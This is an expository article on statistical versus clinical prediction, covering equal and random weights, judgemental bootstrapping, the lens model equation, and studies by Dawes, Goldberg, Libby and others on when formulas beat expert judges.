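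With two variables, suppose that one person scores cases by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y. If X and Y are standardised and uncorrelated, the covariance of the two sums is 2 + 2 = 4 and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. The sums therefore correlate 4/5 = .80, even though the two people hold opposite views about which variable matters more. If X and Y have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the sums is

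(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

which is .93 when ρ is .5.

Because of this agreement, the sums also predict with similar accuracy. The validity of any weighted sum equals the validity of the best-weighted sum multiplied by the correlation between the two sums. If the best weights for two uncorrelated variables are 2 and 1, and someone uses 1 and 1, the two sums correlate .95, so a validity of .50 falls only to .47.

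The effect grows with the number of variables. Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that with enough positively correlated variables, almost any positive weights lead to the same predictions. For example, if ten variables all correlate .5 with one another and two sets of weights are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the two weighted sums will typically correlate about .97. With fifty variables, the correlation is about .99.

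Wainer calculated how much accuracy is lost by using equal weights instead of the true ones. He took k uncorrelated, standardised variables whose true weights are spread evenly between .25 and .75, and gave each a weight of .5. He put the average loss at k/96 of the outcome's variance, but he seems to have dropped a factor of two, since the same assumptions give k/48. With three variables, the true weights would explain 81 percent of the variance, and equal weights would explain about 6 percentage points less, rather than 3. That loss is still modest, although few outcomes in psychology are nearly so predictable.

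One can also prove that equal weights do better than random weights do on average. Over thousands of random models, the average weight is nearly the same for every variable, so averaging the models' predictions gives the same ranking as an equally weighted sum. This average is more valid than the separate predictions are on average. For m standardised predictions, the earlier formula for the correlation of a sum gives the validity of their average as the sum of their validities divided by a square root. The predictions correlate less than perfectly with one another, so the expression under the root is less than m², and the root is less than m. The validity of the average is therefore greater than the sum of the validities divided by m, which is the average validity of the separate predictions. The proof requires the validities to add up to more than zero, which is why the signs matter. An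 individual random set may still do better than equal weights.

### Where equal weights do badly

The argument for a flat maximum fails if the variables, once oriented, are negatively correlated. In the example with X and Y, the correlation between the two sums falls to .50 when ρ is −.5 and to zero when ρ is −.8, so the two people's rankings would then be unrelated. Negative correlations are likely among cases that have passed a screening on the same variables. Among applicants who only just reach a minimum total, for instance, those with lower test scores must have higher grades.

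Negative correlations may also explain why equal weights did so much worse than fitted ones for neurosis and psychosis (.34 against .46). Very distressed patients tend to score high on many scales of a personality test, so their schizophrenia and depression scores probably rise together. But the two scales point to opposite diagnoses, and when a researcher reverses the depression scale, its correlation with the schizophrenia scale becomes negative. There were also 78 patients per variable, which is plenty for fitting weights.

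Equal weights also do badly when one variable matters far more than the rest. Suppose one variable has a validity of .6, four others have .1 each, and all five are uncorrelated. The equally weighted sum has a validity of .45, which is lower than that of the best variable alone. The best weights would give .63. A bankruptcy study that Libby published in 1976 may have been a case like this. He asked 43 loan officers to judge from five financial ratios which 30 of 60 firms would fail within three years, and on average they classified 74 percent of the firms correctly. Dawes notes that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent correctly, while fitted linear models were right for about 78 percent.

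Wrong signs are worse still, as the earlier arithmetic showed, and a variable's own correlation with the outcome does not always show which sign its weight should have. For example, a written test of mechanical skill may partly measure reading ability. Subtracting a reading score can then improve the prediction by removing that part of the test score, even if reading ability has no correlation with job performance. Statisticians call this suppression. Wainer suggests looking for it by fitting a regression, dropping the weak variables, reversing any with large negative weights, and fitting again. If negative weights persist, suppression may be the reason.

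### How many cases fitting requires

The accuracy lost by estimating weights shrinks as cases accumulate, while the accuracy lost by using equal weights stays the same. By Dawes's rule, estimated weights may need as many as 15 or 20 cases per variable before they predict new cases better than equal weights. He bases this on simulations and mathematical work from the early 1970s, and says the number needed also depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the variables are correlated.

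A rough calculation brings out how much it depends on these things. Let R² be the share of the outcome's variance that the best weights would explain, and let L be the share that equal weights lose by comparison. Fitting k weights to n cases loses about (1 − R²)k/n on average. Fitting is therefore the better choice if

n/k > (1 − R²)/L

If the best weights would explain 40 percent of the variance and equal weights 36 percent, fitted weights need more than 15 cases per variable to predict better than equal weights. If the figures are 20 and 19 percent, they need more than 80. If the figures are 20 and 12 percent, 10 cases per variable are enough.

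Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, set a much higher threshold. They advised against regression weights unless the error is extremely small by the standards of social science or there are more than 100 cases per variable. They drew samples from large real and synthetic data sets, derived weights from each sample, and tested how well those weights predicted outcomes in the full data set. Besides equal weights, they tested correlation weights, which weight each variable in proportion to its correlation with the outcome and ignore its overlap with the other variables.

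*Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"*, a 2018 post on the statistics blog Minimally Sufficient, says that equal weights may be good advice for small, noisy samples but argues against them as a blanket rule. Equal weights are biased, but chance patterns in a sample cannot change them, so the bias is worth accepting when there is little data. The post also calls it odd that the full data sets contained the samples used to estimate the regression weights. However, that overlap should have favoured regression, so it cannot explain why regression did worse.

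*Simpler Isn't Better*, a dissertation from Vanderbilt University, disputes the advice more directly. It repeats some of the simulations with parameters limited to a range plausible for the social sciences, and finds that equal and correlation weights can perform quite differently from what Dana and Dawes described. It recommends keeping ordinary regression except in the rare case of strong prior knowledge about how the parameters are related. The disagreement seems to be partly about how unequal the true weights usually are, which probably varies by field.

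In an older paper, *Microcomputer Selection of a Predictor Weighting Algorithm*, Morris found that ordinary regression, equal weights and two other methods each did best under some conditions. He could not tell in advance which would be most accurate for a given data set, so he compared them by cross-validation. With only a few dozen cases, though, cross-validation is too noisy to identify the best method reliably.

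A statistician can also compromise between equal and fitted weights. A commenter on Cook's *Robustness of equal weights* describes equal weighting as extreme shrinkage, which means pulling fitted weights towards some preset pattern so that chance has less effect on them. To pull them towards equality, one chooses the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + λ × Σ(wᵢ − w̄)²

where w̄ is the average weight. If λ is zero, the result is ordinary regression, and a very large λ makes the weights equal. For a given λ, the data count for more as cases accumulate. An expert's stated weights could also take the place of w̄, so that the formula starts from the expert's opinion and departs from it only as far as the evidence warrants.

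### Experts against random weights in hiring

Yu and Kuncel repeated the random-weight experiment on the records of a management consulting firm. Its psychologists, all with doctoral training, had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at a financial services company (A) and a food retailer (B). They used interviews, tests and group exercises to rate each candidate on seven dimensions, such as communication, leadership and motivation. They then combined the seven ratings into an overall rating of the candidate's fit for the job. The outcome was a supervisor's rating of job performance.

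Yu and Kuncel compared the overall rating with formulas based on the same seven dimensions. For each sample, they drew 10,000 sets of random weights from a uniform distribution between 0 and .5. In a second test, they drew seven new weights for every candidate, so no two candidates were scored with the same formula.

| | A (231 candidates) | B, first sample (195) | B, second sample (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
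| Experts' overall rating | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| Simple sum | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Fitted weights, same cases | .25 | .40 | .30 |
| Same random weights for all candidates, average | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Share of these that beat the experts | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| New random weights for each candidate, average | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Share of these that beat the experts | 0% | 8% | 22% |

At Company B, all 10,000 random formulas predicted better than the psychologists, who may also have had other information, such as résumés and personal impressions. At Company A, the psychologists did about as well as the simple sum. The fitted weights look better than they should because Yu and Kuncel tested them on the same cases used to fit them. The usual correction for the number of variables lowers their validities to about .18, .36 and .27, which removes their advantage at Company A.

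Some of the published figures for Company B are inconsistent. In its first sample, the random weights average .34 and the simple sum .33, yet only a third of the random sets beat the sum. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the experts' deficit at Company B is much too large for this kind of discrepancy to explain. Restriction of range could be a more serious problem. If the companies hired people partly on the basis of the overall rating, this would lower the rating's correlation with performance, probably by more than it lowered the correlation for the formulas.

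Drawing new weights for each candidate roughly halved the average validity. The experts did better than most of these formulas, which Yu and Kuncel take as a sign that experts have some idea of what matters. They also conclude that inconsistency greatly reduces the experts' accuracy, and that consistency matters more than the weights.

The second test exaggerates the harm of changing one's mind about what is important, such as whether leadership matters more than motivation. With seven standardised ratings that are not negatively correlated, redrawing the weights for each candidate would lower validity by at most about 13 percent compared with equal weights. Using a single random set for everyone would lower it by about the same amount on average. Validity can fall by half only if the ratings are raw scores with averages well above zero, because a candidate who happens to draw seven large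 weights then gets a high total regardless of the ratings. The test therefore mainly measures the harm done by an overall standard that shifts between candidates, as when an interviewer is generous in the morning and severe in the afternoon.

### Would better experts do better?

Dawes cites results for individual judges to answer a university vice-president who told him that his research proved only that he had used poor judges. Few of Goldberg's clinicians did better than unit weights. None of the 80 Illinois students who predicted grades did better, and a replication at Oregon had the same result. Among Libby's 43 loan officers, 9 did better than the ratio of assets to liabilities and 3 did equally well.

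Some clinicians and loan officers may really be better than a very simple rule, although a few would come out ahead by luck alone. To rely on the better ones, an organisation would have to identify them beforehand, which requires a record of their predictions and the outcomes. If the record also includes the variables, a statistician can use it to fit weights, and none of Goldberg's clinicians did better than fitted weights.

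### Flexible models

Machine-learned models can represent thresholds and interactions that a weighted sum misses. Gradient-boosted trees, for example, add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Foundation models for tables, such as TabPFN, are neural networks already trained on a very large number of other tables, often synthetic ones. *TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated benchmark, reports that boosted trees are still strong, that other neural networks have caught up when given more computing time, and that foundation models excel on smaller data sets. TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2 led the benchmark by September 2026, according to *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026).

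These benchmarks mostly compare flexible models with one another. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested boosted trees, neural networks and TabPFN on up to 3,030 data sets and found that no model dominated, but the models it describes include neither a fitted linear model nor a simple sum. Its data sets average nearly 50,000 rows, and it excluded any with fewer than 100. An employer with 60 past hires can learn little from these benchmarks about which method to use.

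*Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) includes logistic regression, which turns a fitted weighted sum into a probability. On a breast cancer data set, logistic regression had an AUC of .85, compared with .89 for TabPFN and .83 and .77 for two kinds of boosted trees. On an electricity data set, it had an AUC of .79, compared with .92 for the best boosted trees. With plenty of cases, fitted linear weights should do at least as well as equal ones, so an equally weighted sum would probably have trailed the best boosted trees by at least .13 on the electricity data.

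Flexibility thus adds anything from nothing to a great deal, depending on the problem. For example, Cantrell and colleagues searched through thousands of models of children's lives and usually improved very little on a model with a single variable. Large gains are more likely with many cases and a variable whose effect changes direction or depends strongly on another variable.

A flexible model may also lose its advantage when conditions change. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) divide the true relationship between variables and outcome into a linear part, which they assume is the same everywhere, and a nonlinear part, which may differ between hospitals or periods. Suppose a flexible model has learned the nonlinear part perfectly in one place, but in a new place that part has the same shape and only a times the size. A linear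 model leaves out the nonlinear part, so its extra squared error is proportional to a². The flexible model predicts using the nonlinear part at its original size, so its extra squared error is proportional to (1 − a)². The linear model is therefore more accurate whenever a is below one half.

This is a special case, and Lin and colleagues do not claim that linear models are generally safer. A linear relationship can also disappear in a new setting, and a nonlinear one that holds is worth using. Testing on randomly chosen cases from the same hospital cannot show whether a relationship will hold in a new setting, because those cases share the hospital's peculiarities. The hospital can find out whether a flexible model is worth having by comparing it with a simple sum on patients from a later year or from somewhere else.

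## Replacing the judge with a model of the judge

Fitting weights requires a record of outcomes, and many judges work without one. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who talks to callers and rates how likely each is to attempt suicide. The psychologist can record a caller's sex, education, earlier attempts and access to a weapon, but only occasionally learns what a caller did afterwards. Goldberg supposes that the ratings have a validity of about .40, and thinks this could be raised without collecting outcomes. Like Dawes, he expects a formula that imitates the ratings to keep the psychologist's usual way of weighing the facts and leave out the effects of fatigue and distraction, which can only lower the validity.

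The method has three steps:

1. The judge makes judgements on many cases for which the variables are available as numbers.
2. A statistician regresses the judgements on the variables, which gives the weighted sum that comes closest to them.
3. The organisation applies this weighted sum to new cases in the judge's place.

The weighted sum is called a model of the judge. None of the steps uses outcomes. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, credits Dawes with the name "bootstrapping", which suggests that forecasters can lift themselves by their own bootstraps. Statisticians use the same word for the unrelated technique of drawing many new samples from one data set to see how much an estimate varies, so researchers often call the method described here "judgemental bootstrapping".

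The idea of modelling a judge is older than the debate about clinical prediction. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, suggested using linear models to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind". He drew on a 1917 study by Hughes, in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the yield. According to Armstrong, a model of the typical expert came close to the experts' ratings but correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear. A model of a judge reproduces the effects of the judge's mistaken beliefs as well as the correct ones.

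### Fitting the model

Armstrong advises asking several experts what information they use, and including variables they may not know they use. An interviewer may believe she considers only job skills when a candidate's height, looks or accent also affects her ratings. If height affects her ratings and the regression leaves it out, variables correlated with height will pick up some of its weight. So it makes sense to include height when fitting the model and drop it when scoring candidates.

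Judgements are often easier to collect than outcomes, since the judge can rate invented cases. This helps when a variable has hardly varied. If a product's price has been constant for years, sales records cannot show what a price rise would do, but an expert can predict sales at several invented prices. Invented cases can also keep the variables uncorrelated, which makes the weights easier to estimate. Armstrong suggests a minimum of roughly 20 invented cases, or more than 100 real ones, and would rarely use more than five variables.

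The regression weights can be misleading as a guide to what the judge relies on. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, gives an example in which the judgements correlate .40 with one variable and zero with a second, and the two variables correlate .71 with each other. The regression gives them weights of .80 and −.57. This is another case of suppression, and the second variable would get its weight even if the judge had never seen it. Hoffman proposed multiplying each weight by the variable's correlation with the judgements and dividing by the squared multiple correlation, which gives the two variables relative weights of 1 and 0.

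Hoffman called such a formula "paramorphic", meaning that it can reproduce judgements without describing the judge's thoughts. A doctor's diagnoses may closely follow a weighted sum even if the doctor does no arithmetic.

### The lens model equation

Psychologists work out when the model will predict better than the judge with an equation from 1964. It formalises Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person sees the outcome only through a set of imperfect variables, as if through a lens. The equation is

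r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

and its terms are as follows:

- r_a, often called achievement, is the judge's validity, the correlation between judgements and outcomes.
- R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that fits them best. It measures how predictable the outcome is from a sum of these variables.
- R_s is the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that fits them best. It measures the judge's consistency.
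- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums, and measures how well the judge's weights match the right ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave over, that is, between the errors in predicting the outcomes and the errors in predicting the judgements.

The equation follows from splitting the outcomes and the judgements into two parts each. If both are standardised, the weighted sum of the variables fitted to the outcomes has a variance of R_e², and the remainder has a variance of 1 − R_e². The judgements split in the same way into parts with variances of R_s² and 1 − R_s². Regression makes each remainder uncorrelated with all the variables, and therefore with both sums. The correlation between judgements and outcomes is then the total of two terms. The first is the correlation between the two sums, G, multiplied by their standard deviations, R_e and R_s, and the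 second is the correlation between the two remainders, C, multiplied by theirs.

A model of the judge consists of the judge's weighted sum alone. Since the remainder of the outcomes is uncorrelated with that sum, the model's validity is

r_m = G R_e

This is the first half of the equation with R_s set to 1, so the model has the judge's weights and perfect consistency. But it has also lost the second half of the equation. The judge therefore predicts better than the model only if what the model loses is worth more than the consistency it gains:

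C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²) > G R_e (1 − R_s)

Solving for C gives

C > [G R_e / √(1 − R_e²)] × √[(1 − R_s) / (1 + R_s)]

A judge may depart from a weighted sum because of noise caused by boredom or a distracting telephone call, for example. The judge may also have noticed that two symptoms together mean something that neither means alone, or may know a fact that is not among the variables. All of these departures lower R_s, so a low R_s does not show why the judge departed from the sum. Noise is unrelated to the outcome, so a C above zero suggests that some departures reflect valid insight, although noise still pulls C towards zero.

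### Goldberg's clinicians

Goldberg tested the method on the 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their personality test scores. Paul Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed that the meaning of one score on the test depended heavily on the others. If they were right, a sum of the scores should have been a very poor substitute for a clinician. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and the clinicians rated each site's patients separately on an 11-step scale. They had to place a fixed share of patients at each step, so no clinician could rate everyone as more psychotic than a colleague did.

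| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| G | .68 | .72 |
| R_e | .46 | .46 |
| R_s | .77 | .89 |
| C | .08 | .13 |
| Validity of the judgements | .28 | .35 |
| Validity of the model | .31 | .33 |
| C needed for the judge to win | .13 | .09 |

The first column gives the mean of each quantity across the clinicians, and the last row is the author's arithmetic. For the typical clinician, the model's validity is .68 × .46 = .31. Perfect consistency adds about .07 to the clinician's validity, and leaving out the remainder lowers it by about .05. The clinicians therefore had some insight that their weighted sums missed, but it raised their validity slightly less than their inconsistency lowered it.

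The models were more valid than the clinicians they imitated in 25 of the 29 cases. The largest gain in validity was .07 and the largest loss was .01. The models also tended to do better on patients who had not been used to fit them. When Goldberg fitted each model to a seventh of the patients and compared it with the clinician on the rest, the model did better in 79 percent of the comparisons. When he used a tenth of the patients, or 86, it did better in 72 percent. The average gain was .02 in both tests.

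The results differed between hospitals. In one sample of 181 patients, the typical clinician had a validity of .20, the model had a validity of .13, and C was .19. About half of the clinicians' validity in that sample came from the remainder. In the smallest sample, with 42 patients, C was −.16 and the model did better by .10. Samples of this size give unstable estimates of C, so it is hard to say whether the clinicians saw more in some hospitals' patients than in others'.

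### Averaging several judges

The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings predicted slightly better than a model of that average, and better than the typical clinician's model. The noise in one clinician's ratings is unrelated to the noise in another's, so it largely cancels in an average, while any insight the clinicians share remains. This is why both R_s and C are higher in the second column of the table. A model removes the whole remainder, including the insight, and the average contains too little noise for a model to improve on it.

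Most of the benefit of averaging nevertheless came from the same source as the benefit of modelling. By the lens model equation, the weighted sums contributed about .24 to the typical clinician's validity and .29 to the validity of the average judgement, while the remainders contributed about .05 to each.

Averaging far fewer than 29 clinicians would have been enough to match the model of one clinician. The earlier formula for the validity of a sum also applies here, with judges in place of variables. Averaging all 29 raised validity from .28 for a typical clinician to .35, so their ratings must have correlated about .63 with one another. The average of two clinicians would then have a validity of about .31, the same as a model of one clinician, and the average of five about .33. (This is the author's calculation from rounded figures.) An organisation that can afford a second opinion on every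 case can therefore get about the same improvement without building a model.

Averaging the clinicians' judgements requires several people to judge every case. Goldberg suggests doing so where a small gain in validity is very important, and otherwise modelling either the average or the clinician who agrees with it most. The best model of a single clinician had a validity of .43, close to the .44 of a simple formula that added three of the scales and subtracted two. Goldberg also looked for a way to identify the best clinician without outcome data. The most consistent clinicians were no more accurate than the others. Models of clinicians who agreed closely with the average did about as well as the average, whereas models of those who disagreed with it were either much better or much worse.

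Other studies conflict on whether a model predicts better than the average of several judges' forecasts. In a 1976 study by Roose and Doherty, 16 managers predicted the success of life insurance agents, and a model of their consensus did not improve on their combined forecasts. In the Illinois study of first-year grades, however, most of the models predicted better than the combined forecasts of all the student judges (98 according to Armstrong, 80 according to Dawes). Noise in individual judgements cannot explain this result, because it would almost vanish in an average of so many people. Presumably the students departed from a weighted sum in some shared way that did not help predict grades.

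### Libby's loan officers

The best-known apparent failure of the method is Libby's 1976 study of loan officers predicting bankruptcy. Dawes reports that the officers classified 44.4 of the 60 firms correctly on average, while their models classified only 43.3 correctly. The difference was statistically significant, and 77 percent of the officers did better than their models. Libby suggested that the method might fail with highly skilled experts who predict a very reliable outcome. When he showed the officers ten of the firms a second time, they gave the same answer in 89 percent of cases, which left little noise for a model to remove.

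Goldberg reanalysed the data in the same year. Many of the financial ratios had very skewed distributions, with a few firms far above the rest. In a weighted sum, a ratio of 20 counts ten times as much as a ratio of 2, but a loan officer may regard both simply as healthy. A few extreme firms can distort the weights applied to all the others. Goldberg rescaled the ratios to make their distributions closer to normal and fitted the models again, and 72 percent of them did better than the officers.

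Goldberg knew that the first models had done worse than the officers when he chose to rescale the variables, which is a reason for some caution. But rescaling skewed variables is routine and doesn't require knowing which firms failed, so he could not have adjusted it to fit the outcomes. The reanalysis also changes what the original result means. The officers beat the first models largely because they read the ratios sensibly, and an analyst can build that reading into the variables before fitting a model. Both comparisons were close, and the original difference was about one firm in 60.

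### Results across many tasks

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the algebra with results from many studies and concluded that a model of the judge improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He therefore thought people could apply the method blindly where outcome data are missing.

Armstrong found eleven direct comparisons between judges' forecasts and those of models of the judges. By his own scoring, the models were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one, and tied in two. In one of the eight, 13 managers forecast how many advertising pages *Time* magazine would sell in a year, and models of the managers reduced the average error by 6.4 percent. A model fitted to actual sales was more accurate still. Armstrong also cites studies of production planning, including one in which Kunreuther estimated that an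 electronics firm could have given better service with a 25 percent smaller inventory by following a two-variable model based partly on its managers' past decisions.

The models did worse than the judges in only one case, in which 116 Israeli army interviewers rated the prospects of 26,197 conscripts. The interviewers' ratings had a validity of .230 for predicting disciplinary trouble over the next three years, and the models' had .216. Armstrong argues that the models did worse because they consistently applied the interviewers' mistaken preference for independent conscripts, although independence should have no bearing on discipline. The lens model equation implies that this is at most part of the explanation. A wrong weight lowers G, which reduces the validity of the interviewer and the model alike. As long as G is above zero, the model can do worse only if the interviewers' departures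 from their weighted sums were related to the outcome, so the interviewers must have noticed something about the conscripts that the models did not capture.

The largest review of the equation's terms is by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, who collected 259 tasks from 78 papers. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249.) The average judge had a validity of .55 and the average model .64. The averages of the other terms, for all judges and for the two extremes of expertise, were as follows:

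| | All tasks | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | .81 | .83 | .68 |
| R_e | .79 | .81 | .74 |
| R_s | .80 | .79 | .83 |
| C | .05 | .03 | .17 |

Entering these averages in the equation gives a gain from modelling of about .13 for novices but only .02 for experts. These gains are approximate because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. For all tasks together, the same calculation gives .11, while the reported figures differ by .09. But it explains why experts are harder to replace. Their C is much higher than the novices', so a model of an expert leaves out more useful information.

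The overall gain of .09 probably exaggerates what most organisations could expect. Four fifths of the tasks came from laboratories, where experimenters often calculated the outcomes from their own formula. Many papers gave no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero, which is reasonable for artificial tasks but rules out any insight by the judge. Where judges had to find or infer the variables themselves, C averaged .13, compared with .03 where the experimenter supplied them. These judges probably used information that the researchers had not recorded. Models also outperformed judges by less when the judges had more expertise or a chance to learn the task.

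*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers only realistic tasks and excludes studies that gave judges feedback. It includes 52 tasks from 35 studies, with 1,110 models of individual judges. The models did better than the judges in 42 of the tasks, and their average advantage in validity was .07, with a 95 percent confidence interval of .01 to .13. The advantage was .12 for novices and .03 for experts, and the interval for experts, −.07 to .10, includes zero. In medicine the average advantage was zero.

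These figures are close to the shortcut results, but they don't establish whether the models' advantage depends on expertise. Kaufmann and Wittmann repeated the analysis on 31 of the studies, using corrections for measurement error and similar problems from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013). The corrections raised the models' overall advantage from .07 to .23, and it was now slightly larger over experts (.22) than over novices (.17). Only one of the studies gave experts and novices the same tasks, which were four kinds of weather forecast, and the models had no advantage in any of them.

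Reviewers can score even a single study differently. Armstrong counts Roose and Doherty's study of insurance managers as a negligible gain for the models, whereas Kaufmann and Wittmann calculate a loss of .08. On the present evidence, a model will usually predict a little better than one inexperienced judge. For an experienced judge, especially one who sees more than the recorded variables, nobody can tell in advance whether the model or the judge will predict better. Camerer's advice to apply the method blindly is too strong for such a judge, though a small loss of validity may be worth accepting if the expert's time is expensive.

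### Consistency or expertise

Dawes doubted that a model's success comes from the judge's expertise, because random weights with the right signs had done about as well on average.

In the lens model equation, dividing a formula's validity by R_e gives its G, which measures how well its weights match the best ones. In Goldberg's data, G was about .65 for the average set of random weights, .68 for the typical clinician and .74 for equal weights. The clinicians knew a little about the relative importance of the scales, but would have done better to weight them equally. Most of the advantage their models had over them came from consistency.

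The judge's knowledge can still help set the signs of the weights. The random weights had the right signs from the start, whereas a model of a judge has to get its signs from the judgements. If no one has worked out whether each variable should count for or against, modelling an experienced judge is one way to do it. Once the signs are known, equal weights are the better choice, because they predicted better than the average model of the judge in all five of Dawes and Corrigan's comparisons and required no judgements.

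Judges can also learn good weights if they are told the right answers often enough. In the ellipse experiment, the six judges rated all 180 ellipses on each of 11 days and saw the correct value after each rating. The models of the judges had an average validity of .89, compared with .84 for random weights. As Armstrong notes, a formula using the judges' stated weights also reached .89. Clinicians and admissions committees almost never get this kind of training. If complete outcomes are available for such training, a statistician can use them to fit the weights directly.

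A model of the judge can also be used to screen applicants. Dawes used regression to predict the Oregon admissions committee's decisions on 384 applicants from the contents of their files. The model's scores correlated .78 with the decisions, and the committee had admitted nobody from the lowest 55 percent of scores. It could therefore have let the model reject those applicants and spent its time on the rest, without losing anyone it wanted. We can't tell from this whether the committee wanted the right people.

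A model of a judge can also expose a mistaken belief once some outcomes are known. In a 1984 study by Werner and others, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 psychiatric patients would become violent. A patient's suspiciousness correlated .49 with their predictions but −.03 with actual assaults in the following week. With only 40 patients, the second correlation has a confidence interval of roughly −.34 to .28, but even the upper end is well below .49. Replacing the psychiatrists with models of their judgement would have preserved the error, but showing them the two correlations might have corrected it.

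### More flexible models of a judge

A linear model leaves out any rule that a weighted sum cannot express. In 1960, Hoffman proposed models that include products of variables, for judges who interpret one fact in light of another. Machine-learning methods such as boosted trees can search for these combinations automatically when trained to predict past judgements.

The lens model equation still holds if the best predictions of any form replace the two weighted sums. The part of the judgements that the predictions don't explain is then unrelated to the variables in any way, so it can contain only noise and information from outside the variables. A perfectly fitted flexible model would therefore keep all the insight the judge draws from the recorded variables. It would also keep every systematic mistake, including complicated ones that a weighted sum would have left out.

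Goldberg's data give a rough idea of how much a flexible model might add. His clinicians saw only the 11 scores, so all of their insight came from the recorded variables. Averaging their ratings removed most of the noise but kept any complex rules they shared. The average had a validity of .35, and the linear model of it had a validity of .33. A flexible model of the clinicians' shared judgement could therefore have gained about .02 over the linear one, and a little more if some noise remained in the average. It would also have needed more judgements to fit, because a flexible model can reproduce the noise in a small sample along with the rules. Fitting weights to the patients' actual diagnoses raised the validity to .46.

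An organisation may build a model of its judges without realising it. Suppose an employer trains a program on past hiring decisions and finds that it agrees with the recruiters on 90 percent of new applicants. This figure measures how predictable the recruiters are, which corresponds to R_s in the equation. It would be just as high if the recruiters had consistently chosen the wrong people. To measure validity, the employer would have to compare the program's scores with the later job performance of the people hired.

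## Testing whether the judge knows something the model does not

A judge who is less accurate than a model may still know something that the model lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give an artificial example in which

outcome = X + U + noise

The model uses X but has no record of U, so its best prediction is X itself. The judge sees both but handles them crudely. She counts only whether each is positive (+1) or negative (−1), and makes random errors of her own:

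judge's prediction = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise

X is uniformly distributed from −2 to 2 and U from −1 to 1, and each noise term has a standard deviation of 1. In simulations, the mean squared error was 1.33 for the model and 2.67 for the judge. The judge's error equals the variance of the outcome, so she would have done just as well by predicting the average every time. Even the best rescaling of her predictions lowers her error only to 1.92. But by the author's calculation, a regression on both X and her prediction has an error of about 1.22, lower than the model's, because her prediction contains some information about U.

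A second judge, who ignores U and predicts sign(X) + noise, would also have an error of 2.67, but his prediction would add nothing to a model that already uses X. Comparing the two judges' accuracy therefore cannot show which of them is worth keeping.

### Patterns and unrecorded facts

A judge may know of a pattern among the model's existing variables that the model is too simple to capture. A richer model could learn that pattern. The judge may also know a fact that nobody recorded, like U in the example, which no model can learn from the existing records.

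Any insight that Goldberg's clinicians had beyond a weighted sum must have come from a pattern among their patients' scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality test. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, recounts that Goldberg looked for such a pattern and did not find one. None of the nonlinear rules he tried did better than his simple sum of five scales. In 1971 he tested whether 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly used could predict the errors of a linear model. Only one had a statistically significant correlation with the errors, when about three would be expected by chance.

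Ganzach searched the clinicians' judgements instead of their stated rules. He had found in 1995 that the judgements depended on what he called scatter, which measures how far a patient's scores on a group of related scales spread around their average. For q scales with scores X₁ to X_q and an average of F,

scatter = √[(X₁ − F)² + … + (X_q − F)²]

Suppose two patients have the same average score on the mania and schizophrenia scales, but one has two moderate scores and the other has one high and one low. The clinicians tended to rate the second patient as more psychotic. This made sense because a single strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis under the diagnostic system of the time. Uneven scores on the neurotic scales pointed towards neurosis for the same reason.

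Ganzach added both kinds of scatter to Goldberg's five-scale formula. When he fitted the new formula to 402 patients and tested it on the 861 patients the clinicians had judged, its validity was .46, compared with .44 for the original. When he reversed the two sets, the new formula's validity was .45, compared with .41. Some of the hospital staff had seen the test results before making their diagnoses, so scatter might have predicted the diagnoses because of how staff read the test. But it predicted at least as well for the 300 patients whose results the staff had not seen.

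The clinicians' usual rules were therefore of no use, as Goldberg said, but if he concluded that there was no useful pattern to find, he was wrong. Across the 29 clinicians, those who relied more on psychotic scatter tended to have more valid insight beyond a weighted sum, with a correlation of .57. The gain is small, at two to three percent of the variation in diagnoses, and the formula can now apply the pattern without a clinician. An analyst who borrows patterns from judges must still test each one against outcomes, because a third nonlinear rule that Ganzach found in the same judgements did not help to predict the diagnoses.

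Unrecorded facts can matter even where researchers have recorded a great deal. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews by Lundberg and others with participants in the Fragile Families study, whose thousands of variables had predicted little. The interviews showed that unmeasured circumstances had been crucial to how people's lives turned out. A teacher or social worker would not necessarily have known about those circumstances or predicted well from them.

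### Adding the judge's prediction to the regression

The simplest test is to fit one model that predicts the outcome from the recorded variables, fit a second that also includes the judge's prediction, and see whether the second predicts new cases better. The terms of the lens model equation give the size of the gain. The recorded variables leave a share 1 − R_e² of the outcome's variance unexplained. Only the part of the judge's predictions that the variables do not explain can add information. Its correlation with the unexplained part of the outcome is C, so it explains a share C² of the unexplained variance.

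The gain in explained variance is therefore

C²(1 − R_e²)

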